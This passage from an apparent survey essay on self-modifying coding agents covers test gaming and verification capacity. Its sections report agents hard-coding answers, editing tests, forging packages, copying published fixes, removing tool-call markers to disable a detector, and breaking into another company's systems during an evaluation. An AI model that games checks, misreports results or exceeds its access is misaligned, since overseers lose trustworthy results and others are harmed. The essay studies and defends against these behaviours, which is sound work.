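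The highest-scoring agent may not be the best parent. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) tested this with four groups of four agents, and each agent produced several modified versions. The highest-scoring agent in each group was never the one whose offspring improved most on average. This is consistent with the case for keeping weaker agents, but with only four groups, the same result would occur 32% of the time if scores had nothing to do with later improvement. Weaker agents also have more room to improve.

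Choosing one agent from the archive to use is subject to the winner's curse. *SelfSearch* (2026) includes, as a comparison method, an archive search that picks the best of ten revisions by their scores on ten tasks. At a 50% success rate, each score has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Testing the few leading agents on fresh tasks before choosing would reduce this problem and require much less testing than certifying every change.

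An archive therefore helps most while large improvements are still available. On Terminal-Bench, GEPA could return to earlier prompts, but it was still one of the two methods whose apparent gains disappeared when Zeng and colleagues re-evaluated them. Its search there was short, and a longer one might have done better. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether noise limits searches for ordinary programs, as in AlphaEvolve, where a program's output can be checked exactly and with little computation. Measurements of a program's speed are still noisy, however.

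## Changes that satisfy the tests but not the specification

An agent can write a change to pass the tests instead of meeting the specification behind them. Its score can then be too high every time. Rerunning the same tests doesn't expose this, though it tends to lower a score that was too high by luck.

### Three programs with the same test report

Suppose an agent has to write the shop's pricing function, and it can see the two tests from the earlier example: 5 items cost 50, and 200 items cost 1,800. The specification also requires refunds for returned items, which neither test covers. Three very different solutions pass both tests:

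| Kind of solution | What the agent writes | What would expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest but incomplete | A function that prices every order correctly and ignores returns | A test of a returned item |
| Fitted to the visible tests | A function that returns 50 for 5 items, 1,800 for 200 items and 0 for anything else | A test of any other order |
| Interference with the tests | Any function at all, plus an edit to the test file so that every price counts as right | Running the original tests |

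An incomplete function needs more work, while one fitted to the tests has to be replaced. Interfering with the tests is worse because it also invalidates the results of every other change checked by the altered tests. The term "test gaming" covers fitting and interference, but not functions that are merely incomplete.

It can be hard to tell an incomplete solution from one fitted to the tests. Suppose a program tries every possibility for small inputs and returns 0 for larger ones. If 0 happens to be right for most large inputs, the program passes many tests. A programmer might submit it as a best effort after failing to solve the problem, or because they had noticed all the zeros in the test file. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) calls such programs heuristic solutions and classes them as misbehaviour, but not as clear cheating. The code would be the same in either case, but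 a note from the agent admitting that the answers for large inputs are guesses would make the solution honest but incomplete.

### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure gaming by using two sets of tests for each of 30 programming tasks. The tasks range from a parser for the data format JSON, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks a single feature. The held-out tests combine features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a held-out test requires all three in one query. The specification calls for such combinations, and the reference programs pass both sets of tests.

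If a program $c$ passes a share $s_{\text{val}}(c)$ of the visible tests and $s_{\text{test}}(c)$ of the held-out ones, the measure is the gap

$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{val}}(c) - s_{\text{test}}(c).$$

Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the held-out results varied widely. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, and weaker models generally had larger gaps than stronger ones.

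The gap grew with the length of the reference program. For each tenfold increase in length, the 90th percentile of the gap (the level that only one run in ten exceeds) rose by about 27 points, or about 8 points per doubling. The paper's abstract gives 28 points for a tenfold increase. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$).

More search did not reliably close the gap. Zhao and colleagues tried refining one program step by step, always keeping the best version so far, and branching out from the highest-scoring version. The typical gap never disappeared, and the largest gaps often grew as the search went on. Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap on the database task from 35 to 9 points, but this amounts to only about three of the task's 11 held-out tests. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points with the added tests.

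The C compiler task also produced the most blatant case of gaming. The agent Codex ran the visible test programs through the GCC compiler and stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines. Its own "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced the stored output. Earlier in the same run, the search had found a genuine compiler:

| | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
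| Genuine compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| Lookup table, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

The search kept the lookup table because it chose by visible score. An acceptance gate with the same rule would do likewise.

### Whether the gap measures gaming

Zhao and colleagues examined the programs and found that few of the gaps came from deliberate exploits like this. Far more often, features worked individually but failed when combined, so the gaps may largely reflect unfinished work.

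Tests that combine features are also harder to pass, even for an honestly written program. Suppose each of its features works in 95% of situations, independently of the others. The program passes 95% of the single-feature tests but only $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ of tests that combine five features, a gap of 18 points.

One of Zhao and colleagues' own results supports this objection. Carlini's team of agents had written its C compiler without using SpecBench, so they could not have fitted it to the benchmark's visible tests. The compiler still passed 97.8% of those tests but only 83.3% of the held-out ones. Most of the failures came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that defines the same variable twice. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking because the compiler's developers had relied on a test suite that also lacked invalid programs, but it looks more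 like a requirement that nobody had tested.

*OWE-Bench* (2026) makes the more general objection that harder hidden cases or noisy measurements can also produce a gap. It therefore subtracts the gap that a fixed reference design shows on the same tests. On one task, designing concrete buildings, the agents' gap in reward exceeded that of the best-known designs by 0.107, and about half of this excess was associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden set. SpecBench's reference programs pass every test, so they have no gap to subtract. They show that an agent could pass the held-out tests, but not how large a gap honest, unfinished work would leave.

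A better control is to have the same agents do the same task without the tests. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, did this with two agents, running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The agents had to rebuild a data table for web pages as a reusable library, and the researchers checked the result with 222 tests on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. The agents had no access to the tests in six runs. In the other 12, they could run the tests but saw only their names and results.

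Without the tests, the agents delivered six genuine libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. With the tests, 11 of the 12 runs passed at least 221, and in the twelfth the agent never ran the suite. But in seven of those 11, the demonstration page contained its own code for at least one major function, such as sorting, while the library's version was unused or missing. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. With column-resizing code disabled in both, one library still "passed" all 29 resizing tests, while another, which its page did use, failed 12.

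This is good evidence that access to the tests changes what agents build, although it comes from 18 runs on a single task. More hidden tests of the page would not have caught the problem, since the page worked, so someone had to check the library itself.

SpecBench's gap is therefore best read as a measure of how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality, and gaming is one of several possible causes. Anyone using tests as an acceptance gate needs to know about the overstatement, whatever its cause.

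### Tests that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids the ambiguity by making the tests contradict the specification. If the task is to recognise prime numbers, for instance, a test might require the code to classify 7 as not prime. Any solution that passes must violate the specification, so the pass rate directly measures how often agents game the tests. The agents could read and edit the tests, but they were instructed not to change them, and to stop and report any that were faulty.

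GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which the researchers had changed one expected result. On LiveCodeBench, a set of short contest-style problems, it passed only 2.9% of such tasks. The agents' methods included editing the tests, recognising a particular test and treating it differently, and creating a value that counts as equal to anything.

Small changes to the set-up greatly reduced how often some models passed the tests by violating the specification. On LiveCodeBench problems with two contradictory tests, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the equivalent SWE-bench tasks, letting the agent stop and ask for human help lowered the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, but lowered it much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

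These models date from 2025, and the rates do not predict behaviour on ordinary tasks, where an honest solution exists. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) draws the same distinction. The rates are more relevant where tests are faulty, which is common even in carefully screened benchmarks. Gabor and colleagues saw the effect on contest problems that they had not deliberately made impossible. Codex hard-coded answers once on 145 problems with sound tests and four times on nine problems whose tests contained errors or rejected some valid answers. Claude Code did so three times on each set. A faulty test can therefore give agents a reason to cheat, as well as reject honest work.

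### Why held-out tests worked in one study and not in another

In EvilGenie, held-out tests did little to help detect cheating. Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Across three coding agents, 14 programs passed every visible test and failed a held-out one, but four of these were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed both the visible and the held-out tests. GPT-5 did better by reading the code. On the problems with sound tests, it wrongly flagged one program and, as far as the researchers know, missed none.

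The difference from SpecBench comes mainly from how the held-out tests were chosen. EvilGenie's are a random sample from the same list as the visible tests, so both sets miss the same kinds of errors. A heuristic that gives the right answer on 95% of that list passes ten held-out tests about 60% of the time. SpecBench's held-out tests deliberately differ from the visible ones. A lookup table would fail either kind of held-out test.

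The programs differ too, since a contest solution is usually one short piece of code, while a database has many parts that can fail to work together. The studies also use held-out tests for different purposes. Gabor and colleagues compared the test results with the judgments of human reviewers, which could have shown that the tests were poor at detecting gaming. SpecBench defines gaming as failing the held-out tests, so its results cannot reveal whether the tests miss gaming or flag it wrongly.

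Model judges have the opposite weakness and do worse on large programs than on short ones. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, judges caught 86–89% of the gamed solutions on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case, the task was to stop using an outdated database setting, but the altered test required that setting to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 complied with the test and justified this as backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the explanation.

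In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote the visible tests from the issue text, and the developers' tests stayed hidden. A self-modifying agent that writes its own tests is in a similar position. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 (21.8%) of the 229 patches that passed the model-written tests failed the developers' tests. With GPT-4o, the share was 33.0%.

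Ahmed and colleagues call this overfitting, but the system that wrote these patches had not seen the tests. The figures therefore mostly reflect tests that were too weak or wrong. The model could fit its patches to the tests only in the next stage, when it revised those that had failed. With Claude, 22 revised patches passed the model-written tests, but 14 of them (64%) failed the developers' tests. Some of the increase in the failure rate must come from harder tasks, since the model revised only patches that had failed at first.

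Hiding the model-written tests during revision, and revealing only whether the patch had passed, hardly helped. Of the 14 patches that passed this way, eight failed the developers' tests. Revising a patch until it passes can still produce one that satisfies only the tests used in revision, even if the model never reads them.

### Copied fixes and forged packages

An agent can also get credit for work it did not do. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs to SWE-Bench Pro after OpenAI and others had found faults in it. One leading model had copied the developers' fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 it no longer solved are 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks.

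A copied fix can be correct, and so may meet the specification for the patch, but it is a misleading measure of the agent's ability. If a self-modifying agent edits its harness to find published answers more easily, its benchmark score rises even though it has become no better at programming.

With the network blocked, some agents forged the software packages they could not download. Their patches passed in the environment where the agents had worked but failed in a clean copy, because the patches did not include the forgeries. Dan and colleagues also showed that the original grading could give full marks to an agent that replaced the program that ran the tests and changed no source code. The new version blocks the network while the agent works and grades each patch in a clean copy. Claude Opus 5 still solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks under these rules, so a very high score is possible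 without gaming.

Agents trying to score well can go far beyond the task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company's systems, and METR's investigation found that they seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

### When later agents inherit the change

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports gaming in a side experiment. The underlying model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. In the experiment, the system modified itself for 150 iterations to try to fix this.

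The harness added markers to its record whenever a tool really ran, so markers in the model's own text showed that the model had invented a call. The score ran from 0 to 2, and one agent reached 1.67 by reducing the invented calls. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector could no longer find invented calls.

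The developers hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. They report that the agents gamed the checks more often when they could see these functions.

Removing the markers does more damage than a gamed patch, which spoils the result of only one task. All the agent's descendants inherit the disabled detector, so they score well on this measure however often they invent results. A later edit could make them invent results more often without lowering the score. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) also warns that a single inflated score can dominate the choice of parents.

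Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, used GPT 5.6 Luna to look for such edits in the published records of several systems. It flagged at least one edit in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations and 73.6% of those in Hyperagents. The final best agents contained an average of 3.5 flagged edits in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in Hyperagents, and some of these dated from the first ten iterations.

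These rates probably overstate the amount of deliberate gaming. Wang and colleagues' definition includes incomplete or wrongly attributed records, whatever the agent's purpose and whether or not the score rose. In a test with planted edits, the auditor found 74.9% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would flag at least one edit in about 48% of iterations containing ten harmless edits, assuming independent errors. The harmless edits in the test closely resembled tampering, so ordinary ones should cause fewer false alarms. The evidence that early edits persist is more convincing than the exact rates, because these systems keep an old edit unless a later one happens to replace it.

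### Hidden tests, protected scorers and second judges

Hidden tests work best when they differ in kind from the visible ones and the agent rarely learns the results. Telling the agent that hidden tests exist is not enough to prevent overfitting. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), both agents knew that the researchers would use held-out data and that memorising the visible data would not help. One Codex run still had an error score of 0.05 on the visible data and 0.59 on the held-out data, although the gaps in the other four runs were below 0.08.

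Hidden tests can also be too strict, as some of SWE-bench's are. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) examined SWE-bench-style tasks that two model judges had flagged for this fault. Of the patches that had failed only the tests for the requested change, 61% passed once the researchers relaxed those tests.

A scorer that the agent cannot edit prevents the crudest kind of tampering. *Harmony Harness* (2026) lets the agent rewrite every file of its own harness but none of the files that score it. When the researchers removed this protection, the agent immediately targeted the scoring program, and the reported scores were 100% on every measure.

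Protecting the scorer's files would not have prevented the marker case, because the agent left the checking functions alone and changed the record they relied on. Software outside the agent's control therefore has to produce that record too, for example by logging which commands actually ran. A protected scorer also does not stop an agent from fitting its code to the tests, as with the lookup table in SpecBench.

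A second judge can read the code and look for changes that merely fit the tests. Vesper, the system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, has a separate agent inspect every candidate that passes, and keeps suspicious ones from becoming parents of later candidates. In experiments with AlphaEvolve, a critique agent reviewed the set-up for known loopholes before each search began. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), this was useful, but gaming still often emerged during the search. One user reported that the system had invented a new type of list and redefined its "length".

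The judge should not have the same weaknesses as the tests. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) warns that passing the tests can make a gamed solution look more credible to a reviewer, which is a reason to withhold the test results from the judge. It also reports that gaming strategies can spread between agents through shared work, so a judge from the same team may have picked them up.

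Having an agent review its own work is even less dependable. In an earlier study, Zhao and colleagues had agents check their changes for signs of gaming whenever their visible score rose. The share of tasks with a visible gain but no real one fell from 78.5% to 59.1% when the agents were speeding up programs for graphics processors, but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of optimisation problems.

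Even an independent judge is less effective against repeated attempts. If it catches 65% of gamed changes, the top of the range on SWE-bench, and its errors are independent of each other, at least one of three gamed changes will get through 73% of the time. In practice, a judge tends to miss the same trick repeatedly, so an agent that finds one such trick can keep using it.

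## Whether checking can keep pace with generation

Larger test suites, fresh benchmark tasks and second judges make an acceptance gate more reliable, but they also make each change more expensive to check. Meanwhile, language models keep getting faster at writing changes. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that agents can therefore speed up coding while verification, coordination and human judgment still hold back the delivery of software. Applied to a self-modifying agent, the argument has three premises:

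1. A change has to pass its checks before anyone builds on it.
2. Checking a change costs more than generating it, and the cost of checking falls more slowly.
3. Cheaper checks let more bad changes through.

If all three hold, how fast the agent can reliably improve depends on its verification throughput, meaning the number of changes it can check to a given standard per unit of time or money.

### The time for one change

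Suppose a change takes 8 hours to write and 2 hours to check. If writing becomes ten times faster, the cycle shrinks from 10 hours to 2.8, which is a 3.6-fold speed-up. Even instant writing would leave the 2 hours of checking, so the speed-up can never exceed fivefold. In general, if writing takes time $W$ and checking takes time $C$, and they become faster by factors $g$ and $v$,

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{W + C}{W/g + C/v}.$$

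With $v = 1$, this is Amdahl's law. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about programs that can only partly run in parallel. Checking was the shorter step at first and became the longer one only because writing sped up. If checking also becomes twice as fast, the overall speed-up rises from 3.6 to 5.6.

Checking takes most of the budget for some self-modifying agents from the start. Testing took about $14,000 of the Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000, so if everything else had been free, the same money would have covered only about 1.6 times as many rounds.

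### A queue of changes

When many agents submit changes to one gate, the changes also have to wait for each other. In the simplest model, changes arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per day, and the gate checks them one at a time. Checks vary randomly in length (following an exponential distribution), and the gate can complete $\mu$ per day on average. The average time from submission to verdict is then

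$$\frac{1}{\mu - \lambda} \text{ days.}$$

For a gate that can check 100 changes a day, at 14.4 minutes each, this gives:

| Changes arriving per day | Average time to a verdict |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 29 minutes |
| 90 | 2.4 hours |
| 99 | 1 day |
| 120 | Grows without limit |

If 120 changes arrive each day and only 100 can be tested, the backlog grows by 20 changes a day. After a month, about 600 changes are in the queue, and a new one waits six days to be tested.

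Failed runs use up capacity too. If 30% of runs fail and authors resubmit each change until it passes, 90 new changes a day require about 129 runs. A gate that can handle 100 runs a day will fall behind, even though it seemed to have more than enough capacity for 90 changes.

A backlog of untested changes can build up only if agents keep writing while they wait for test results. An agent that waits for each result before proposing its next change has no backlog, but it is idle while the tests run, so writing faster would gain it very little.

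Even if all three premises are true, the rate depends on how good the proposed changes are as well as on checking. If the share of correct changes rises from 30% to 60%, the gate lets through twice as many correct ones with no additional checking.

### A growing test suite

If a project starts with no tests, every change adds one, and the gate always runs the whole suite, then $n$ changes require

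$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

test runs. That is 5,050 for 100 changes and 500,500 for 1,000. Ten times as many changes require about a hundred times as many test runs.

In a project that already has a large suite, the test runs added by new tests become significant much later. If the project starts with 6,000 tests, and each change adds one test and reruns the whole suite, the first 1,000 changes require 6 million runs of the old tests, and the new tests add only 8% to that.

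*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 532 Java and 4,350 Python pull requests by five coding agents. Of those that changed the program itself, 50.4% contained no new or altered tests. Omitting tests slows the growth in test runs but may leave new code untested.

### Building on unchecked changes

The first premise is too strong. An agent can build on a change while the checks are still running, and discard the later work if the change fails. An archive of earlier versions helps because other branches can continue when one turns out to be bad.

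Building on unchecked changes works well only if most changes are good. If each change has a 95% chance of being sound, five in a row will all be sound 77% of the time. At 50% each, this falls to 3%. Nearly half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's new agents could not edit code, so long chains of unchecked agents would mostly have been wasted.

An error in an unchecked result can also invalidate work that builds on it. In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. If the error had gone unnoticed for a year, much more work might have depended on that argument.

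Software companies often limit the damage from bad changes with gradual release and rollback. They give the new version a small share of the real work, increase that share if nothing goes wrong, and restore the old version if something does. Suppose checking a change before release costs $10, 5% of changes are bad, and repairing a bad one after release costs $100. Skipping the check then saves $10 and costs $5 on average. If the repair costs $1,000, skipping the check costs $50 on average, so checking first is better.

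Gradual release is also a form of checking, though, and it can be slow. Suppose a coding agent receives 10,000 tasks a day and solves about half, and its developers send 10% of the tasks to a new version. The new version has to attempt about 5,400 tasks, which takes more than five days, to give the developers an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 2 percentage points in the success rate. Users' tasks also come without hidden tests, so the developers need some other sign of success, such as whether users keep the agent's patches.

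Teams needed an average of three manual redeployments to verify one fix suggested by AI, according to a survey reported by IT Brief UK and conducted by Lightrun, a company that sells tools for inspecting running software.

Rollback helps only once somebody has noticed the fault, and it restores the code without undoing what the code did. A faulty agent may have deleted files, sent messages or written misleading notes into its own memory, where the restored version will read them. Later changes that rely on the faulty change also have to be removed or repaired. If the agent can edit the rollback mechanism, a bad edit may disable it.

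### Faster and parallel checks

Machines can run many checks at the same time. A suite of 600 one-minute tests takes ten hours on one machine and one minute on 600. Both use the same total machine time, so running tests in parallel counters the second premise only where time matters more than money. The suite also takes at least as long as its longest test, so a benchmark result that includes a task that takes an agent five hours takes at least five hours.

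Checking an agent consists largely of running it, so a faster model also speeds up the check. In the earlier example, suppose the model accounts for 1.5 of the 2 hours of checking, and compilation and ordinary tests take the other half hour. A model that is ten times faster then shortens the whole cycle from 10 hours to 1.45, a 6.9-fold speed-up, compared with 3.6-fold if checking still took 2 hours.

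However, an agent that keeps improving tends to need more checking per change. Once it has made the easy improvements, the remaining gains are smaller, and detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many tasks. Even if each task costs half as much, certifying the change costs twice as much as before. Better agents also need harder tasks, since they solve nearly all the old ones, and harder tasks usually take longer. For agent benchmarks, this growing need for checking is a better reason to believe the second premise than the cost of running ordinary tests.

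Parallel checks can also miss conflicts between changes that each pass alone but break the program together, as with the function that used cents and the one that used euros. If one pair in 10,000 conflicts this way, 100 simultaneous changes form 4,950 pairs and have a 39% chance of containing at least one conflict. A set of 1,000 changes would contain about 50 conflicting pairs.

Ordinary test pipelines have become somewhat faster. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for other firms, analysed 28.7 million pipeline runs from September 2025 in *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026). The median run took 2.2 minutes, down from 2.7 a year earlier, and the mean fell from 11 to 9.9 minutes. Over the same year, the average number of runs per project rose 59%.

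After a failed run, the typical team took 72 minutes to get back to a passing one, 13% longer than the year before. Finding and repairing the fault presumably took much of that time, so the machines running the tests were probably not the slowest part of the process. Coding agents may be able to find and repair faults faster.

### Cheaper checks that need not be weaker

Engineers have several ways to reduce the work of checking without lowering the standard, which counts against the third premise. One is test selection, in which a tool records which files each test uses and, after an edit, runs only the tests that use the edited file. If an edit to an agent's file editor affects 200 of 6,000 tests, the gate skips about 97% of them. As long as the record is complete, it skips no test that the edit could affect.

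Running only the tests that a change could affect requires a record of which code each test uses. In Python, that record is often incomplete, because a program can decide which code to load while it is running. Selecting tests also saves almost nothing when an agent edits its main prompt, since every benchmark task uses the prompt. A gate can run the full suite once a day to catch failures that selection missed. If that run fails after 100 changes, the gate can find the change responsible by bisection, which means testing the version halfway through the changes, then halfway through the half that contains the fault, and so on. This takes about seven runs.

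Batching applies the same idea before acceptance. The gate tests 16 changes together and accepts them all if they pass. If they fail, it splits them into two groups of eight, tests both, and keeps splitting any group that fails. The saving depends on how many changes are bad:

| Share of changes that fail | Average runs needed for 16 changes |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 10.7 |
| 20% | 16.8 |
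| 30% | 21.0 |

Testing 16 changes separately takes 16 runs, so batching them saves nothing once about a fifth of them fail. This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the tests are never flaky. A false alarm triggers a search for a fault that doesn't exist. If two changes conflict but fall in different halves of the batch, both halves pass and the search doesn't find the cause. Batching is also risky for benchmark scores, because an edit that lowers the agent's score by 1 point can go unnoticed when another raises it by 4.

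A merge queue is designed to catch conflicts between changes by testing each change together with all those ahead of it. These tests can run in parallel, but if a change fails, the queue removes it and restarts the tests of everything behind it. With ten changes in the queue and a failure rate of 1%, the last change's first test run remains valid 91% of the time. At a failure rate of 30%, that drops to 4%. The queue catches a conflict only if some test exercises the conflicting changes together.

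Early stopping ends a check as soon as the verdict is clear. If half of all changes fail, on average a tenth of the way through the suite, stopping at the first failure saves 45% of the work without letting any more bad changes through. It saves nothing on changes that pass. When benchmark scores are noisy, early stopping discards some good agents. For example, an agent that solves half of all tasks will solve two or fewer of its first ten about 5% of the time.

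Batching and merge queues work best when most changes are good. If an agent proposes many bad changes, both methods need more testing per change. Early stopping saves the most testing when many changes fail.

CircleCI's second-quarter report (2026) suggests that many teams could still manage with far fewer pipeline runs per finished change. The median team ran its pipeline about 3.9 times on separate development branches for every run on the main branch, where finished changes come together. The 20 organisations with the most main-branch runs needed only 1.3. With capacity for 100 runs a day, the median team would complete about 20 changes, compared with about 43 at these organisations. The 20 organisations also reduced their computing cost per finished change by 31% in a year, while the median team's cost rose by 13%.

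CircleCI did not measure how many faults got through, so the cheaper checks may also have been weaker. Some checking may have moved to developers' own machines, where it doesn't count as a pipeline run. The cost figures are also hard to reconcile. The top 20 increased their main-branch runs by 72% and spent 31% less per change, which should have raised their total bill by about 19%, but CircleCI reports a rise of 62%. Scheduled runs that belong to no particular change may explain some of the difference.

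### What delivery data show

In CircleCI's annual data, the median team's activity rose by 15% on development branches and fell by 7% on the main branch. Only 70.8% of main-branch runs succeeded, the lowest share in over five years. By the second quarter of 2026, the success rate had recovered to 76.7%, and main-branch activity was the same as a year earlier.

A checking bottleneck would produce this pattern, but other causes could too. Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery* that a pipeline run is neither a deployment nor a finished feature. A team that merges fewer, larger changes would show the same decline without delivering less. CircleCI also did not compare similar teams with and without AI, and it sells products meant to relieve this bottleneck. The software consultancy Thoughtworks sponsored the annual report.

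DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in mid-2025 for *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). It found that AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, a reversal of its 2024 result, but also with higher instability. DORA measures throughput by how often teams deploy changes, how long a change takes to reach users and how quickly teams recover from a failed deployment. Its measure of instability combines the share of deployments that need immediate repair with the share that are unplanned responses to incidents.

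TechTarget's *Google DORA* describes the earlier delivery bottleneck as resolved. More changes got through, and more of them needed repair, which fits the third premise if teams relaxed their checks to keep up. If they had kept their standards and run out of capacity for checking, throughput should have stalled. The survey can't establish that teams relaxed their checks, because it relies on respondents' own accounts and the estimated effects are small.

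Some widely repeated figures are less reliable. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026), a blog post, cites a later DORA report as finding that incidents per pull request rose 242% and monthly incidents rose nearly 60%. If both figures described the same teams, those teams would have merged less than half as many pull requests as before, but the post also describes rising output. The two figures probably come from different data.

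### Human review and automated checks

*Beyond Code Generation* groups test runs, reviewers' time, security analysis, rework and the consequences of missed faults under the term "verification tax". Surveys often combine these too, but an automated gate doesn't wait for human reviewers, so evidence about overloaded reviewers is of little use in judging how fast the gate is.

Sonar, which sells tools that check code, describes a "verification bottleneck" in its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), based on an October 2025 survey of more than 1,100 developers. The survey put AI-generated code at about 42% of the code developers commit, according to TFiR's *AI Coding Has a Trust Problem*. ITPro reports that in a survey by Cloudsmith, which sells software for managing packages, only 67% of developers said they actively review code before deployment. Both surveys mainly concern people's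 ability to verify code.

Pogorelec (2026), in *AI coding boom exposes cracks in cloud development*, reports on a survey by LocalStack, a company that sells software that imitates cloud services so that developers can test without using the real ones. In the survey, 65% of respondents said their teams now produce at least twice as much code as before adopting AI. To test an update, 42% wait more than ten minutes for it to be added to a shared copy of the production system. And 97% reported production failures that such a copy cannot reliably catch, including network problems and differences in resource limits. A faster test environment would not help with those failures, because they appear only in real use.

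Changes to the checking system itself take especially long to integrate. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) matched agents' pull requests that also changed infrastructure with similar ones that changed only the application. Pull requests that changed the test pipeline's configuration took 3.8 times as long to integrate. The delay may include waiting for human reviewers, but some extra scrutiny is reasonable because a bad change to the pipeline affects the test results for every later change.

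Checking may also not be the main delay in releasing software. Sauce Labs' *AI Is Writing Your Code Faster Than Anyone Can Check It* cites a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub in which AI tools raised code output by 741% but software releases by only 20%. Sauce Labs, which sells testing services, attributes the difference to verification. If one treats the two figures as speed-ups in Amdahl's law, writing code made up about 19% of the work behind a release. The other 81% would include design, coordination and deciding what to build, as well as checking.

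### Evidence from AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may explain only part of the increase.

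Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Monitoring is a form of checking, so agents are not always worse at checking than at writing. Building the checks may be harder for them than monitoring. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports a 29% success rate for creating the environments in which models are trained and evaluated.

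TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that tasks agents appear to have completed can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. By October, agents were working about 46 hours a day for each researcher, or 5.7 eight-hour days. A researcher who spent one hour checking every ten hours of agent work would need 4.6 hours a day. The heaviest tenth of users spent at least $23,000 a day on agents, compared with a median of $2,400. If running time rises in proportion to spending, checking at the same rate would take them about 44 hours a day, so they must either check much less of the work or leave most of the checking to machines.

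An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will become the main bottlenecks. This is the reasoning behind Amdahl's law, but the report does not identify checking as the slow step. It names computing power as another limit, which may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

AI development has sped up substantially overall despite bottlenecks. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautioned that the speed-up may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. If so, progress has been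 fastest on the tasks that are easiest to check.

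## Proofs and machine-written tests as stronger checks

Language models can write both software changes and the checks on them. If those checks are good enough, verification can speed up along with code generation. Besides ordinary tests, a model can write machine-checked proofs, which cover every input instead of a sample.

A machine-checked proof is a formal argument in a language such as Lean or Rocq. A small program called the kernel checks every step. For a program $P$, the proof typically establishes that

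$$(x, P(x)) \in \hat{R} \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ that satisfies } A,$$

where $A$ stands for the assumptions and $\hat{R}$ for the property that somebody wrote down. The hat distinguishes this property from $R$, the specification that people actually want the program to meet.

A model's mistakes in writing a proof do little harm because, as the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025), the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. Repeated attempts can't make a false theorem provable, whereas rerunning a flaky test will eventually let a bad change through. The checker can still accept a bad change if $\hat{R}$ is weaker than $R$, if the assumptions do not hold in practice, or if the kernel has a bug.

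### A sorting function that loses items

Suppose an agent rewrites a function that sorts lists of numbers, and the gate requires a proof that the output is in order. If the output has $k$ items, the property is

$$y_1 \le y_2 \le \dots \le y_k.$$

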